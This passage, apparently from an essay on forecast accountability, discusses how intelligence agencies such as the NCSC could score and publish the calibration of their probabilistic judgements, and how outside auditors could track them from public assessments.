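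An agency should score even the forecasts that are too secret to publish. It can resolve them internally and publish only the totals for each probability word. For example, it could report that "of 22 events we called highly likely, 17 happened, four did not and one is in dispute" without revealing a source or target. A parliamentary committee or an auditor with clearance should check a sample of the forecasts.

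Fear of embarrassment is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. One person told Samotin and colleagues that middle managers would be "very apprehensive" about a record of where they had been inaccurate. The fear is reasonable, because if five of 50 forecasts made at 90% turned out wrong, a newspaper could report five blunders even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. If managers use the scores for promotions, analysts will also learn to choose easy questions.

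An agency can reduce these risks by scoring teams rather than individuals, and by publishing all its forecasts at once, alongside the scores of informed outsiders on the same questions. It might also keep the first two years' results internal while it corrects obvious faults, provided it announces in advance when publication will begin. Without that commitment, only agencies with flattering results will publish them, and readers will think too highly of the other agencies.

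### What an outsider can do with public text

An outside auditor does not need to wait for any of this. A university group could save each official assessment on the day it appears, list every sentence about the future, and have two people independently record the probability word, the event and the date. It could then publish its own resolution criteria for the usable forecasts and invite the agency to correct any misreading before the outcome is known. It could also ask a panel to estimate probabilities for the same events, to compare later with the agency's. In early December 2026 there is still time to do this for the NCSC's forecasts "to 2027", even on the earliest reading of the due date.

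The auditor cannot learn from public text what probability the analyst had in mind, which forecasts the agency chose not to publish, or which attacks are known only from classified sources. Judging the NCSC's calibration from its key judgements would also take many years, because so few of them are usable. But the auditor could report each year how many new forecasts could be scored, and the agency could improve that figure in its next assessment.
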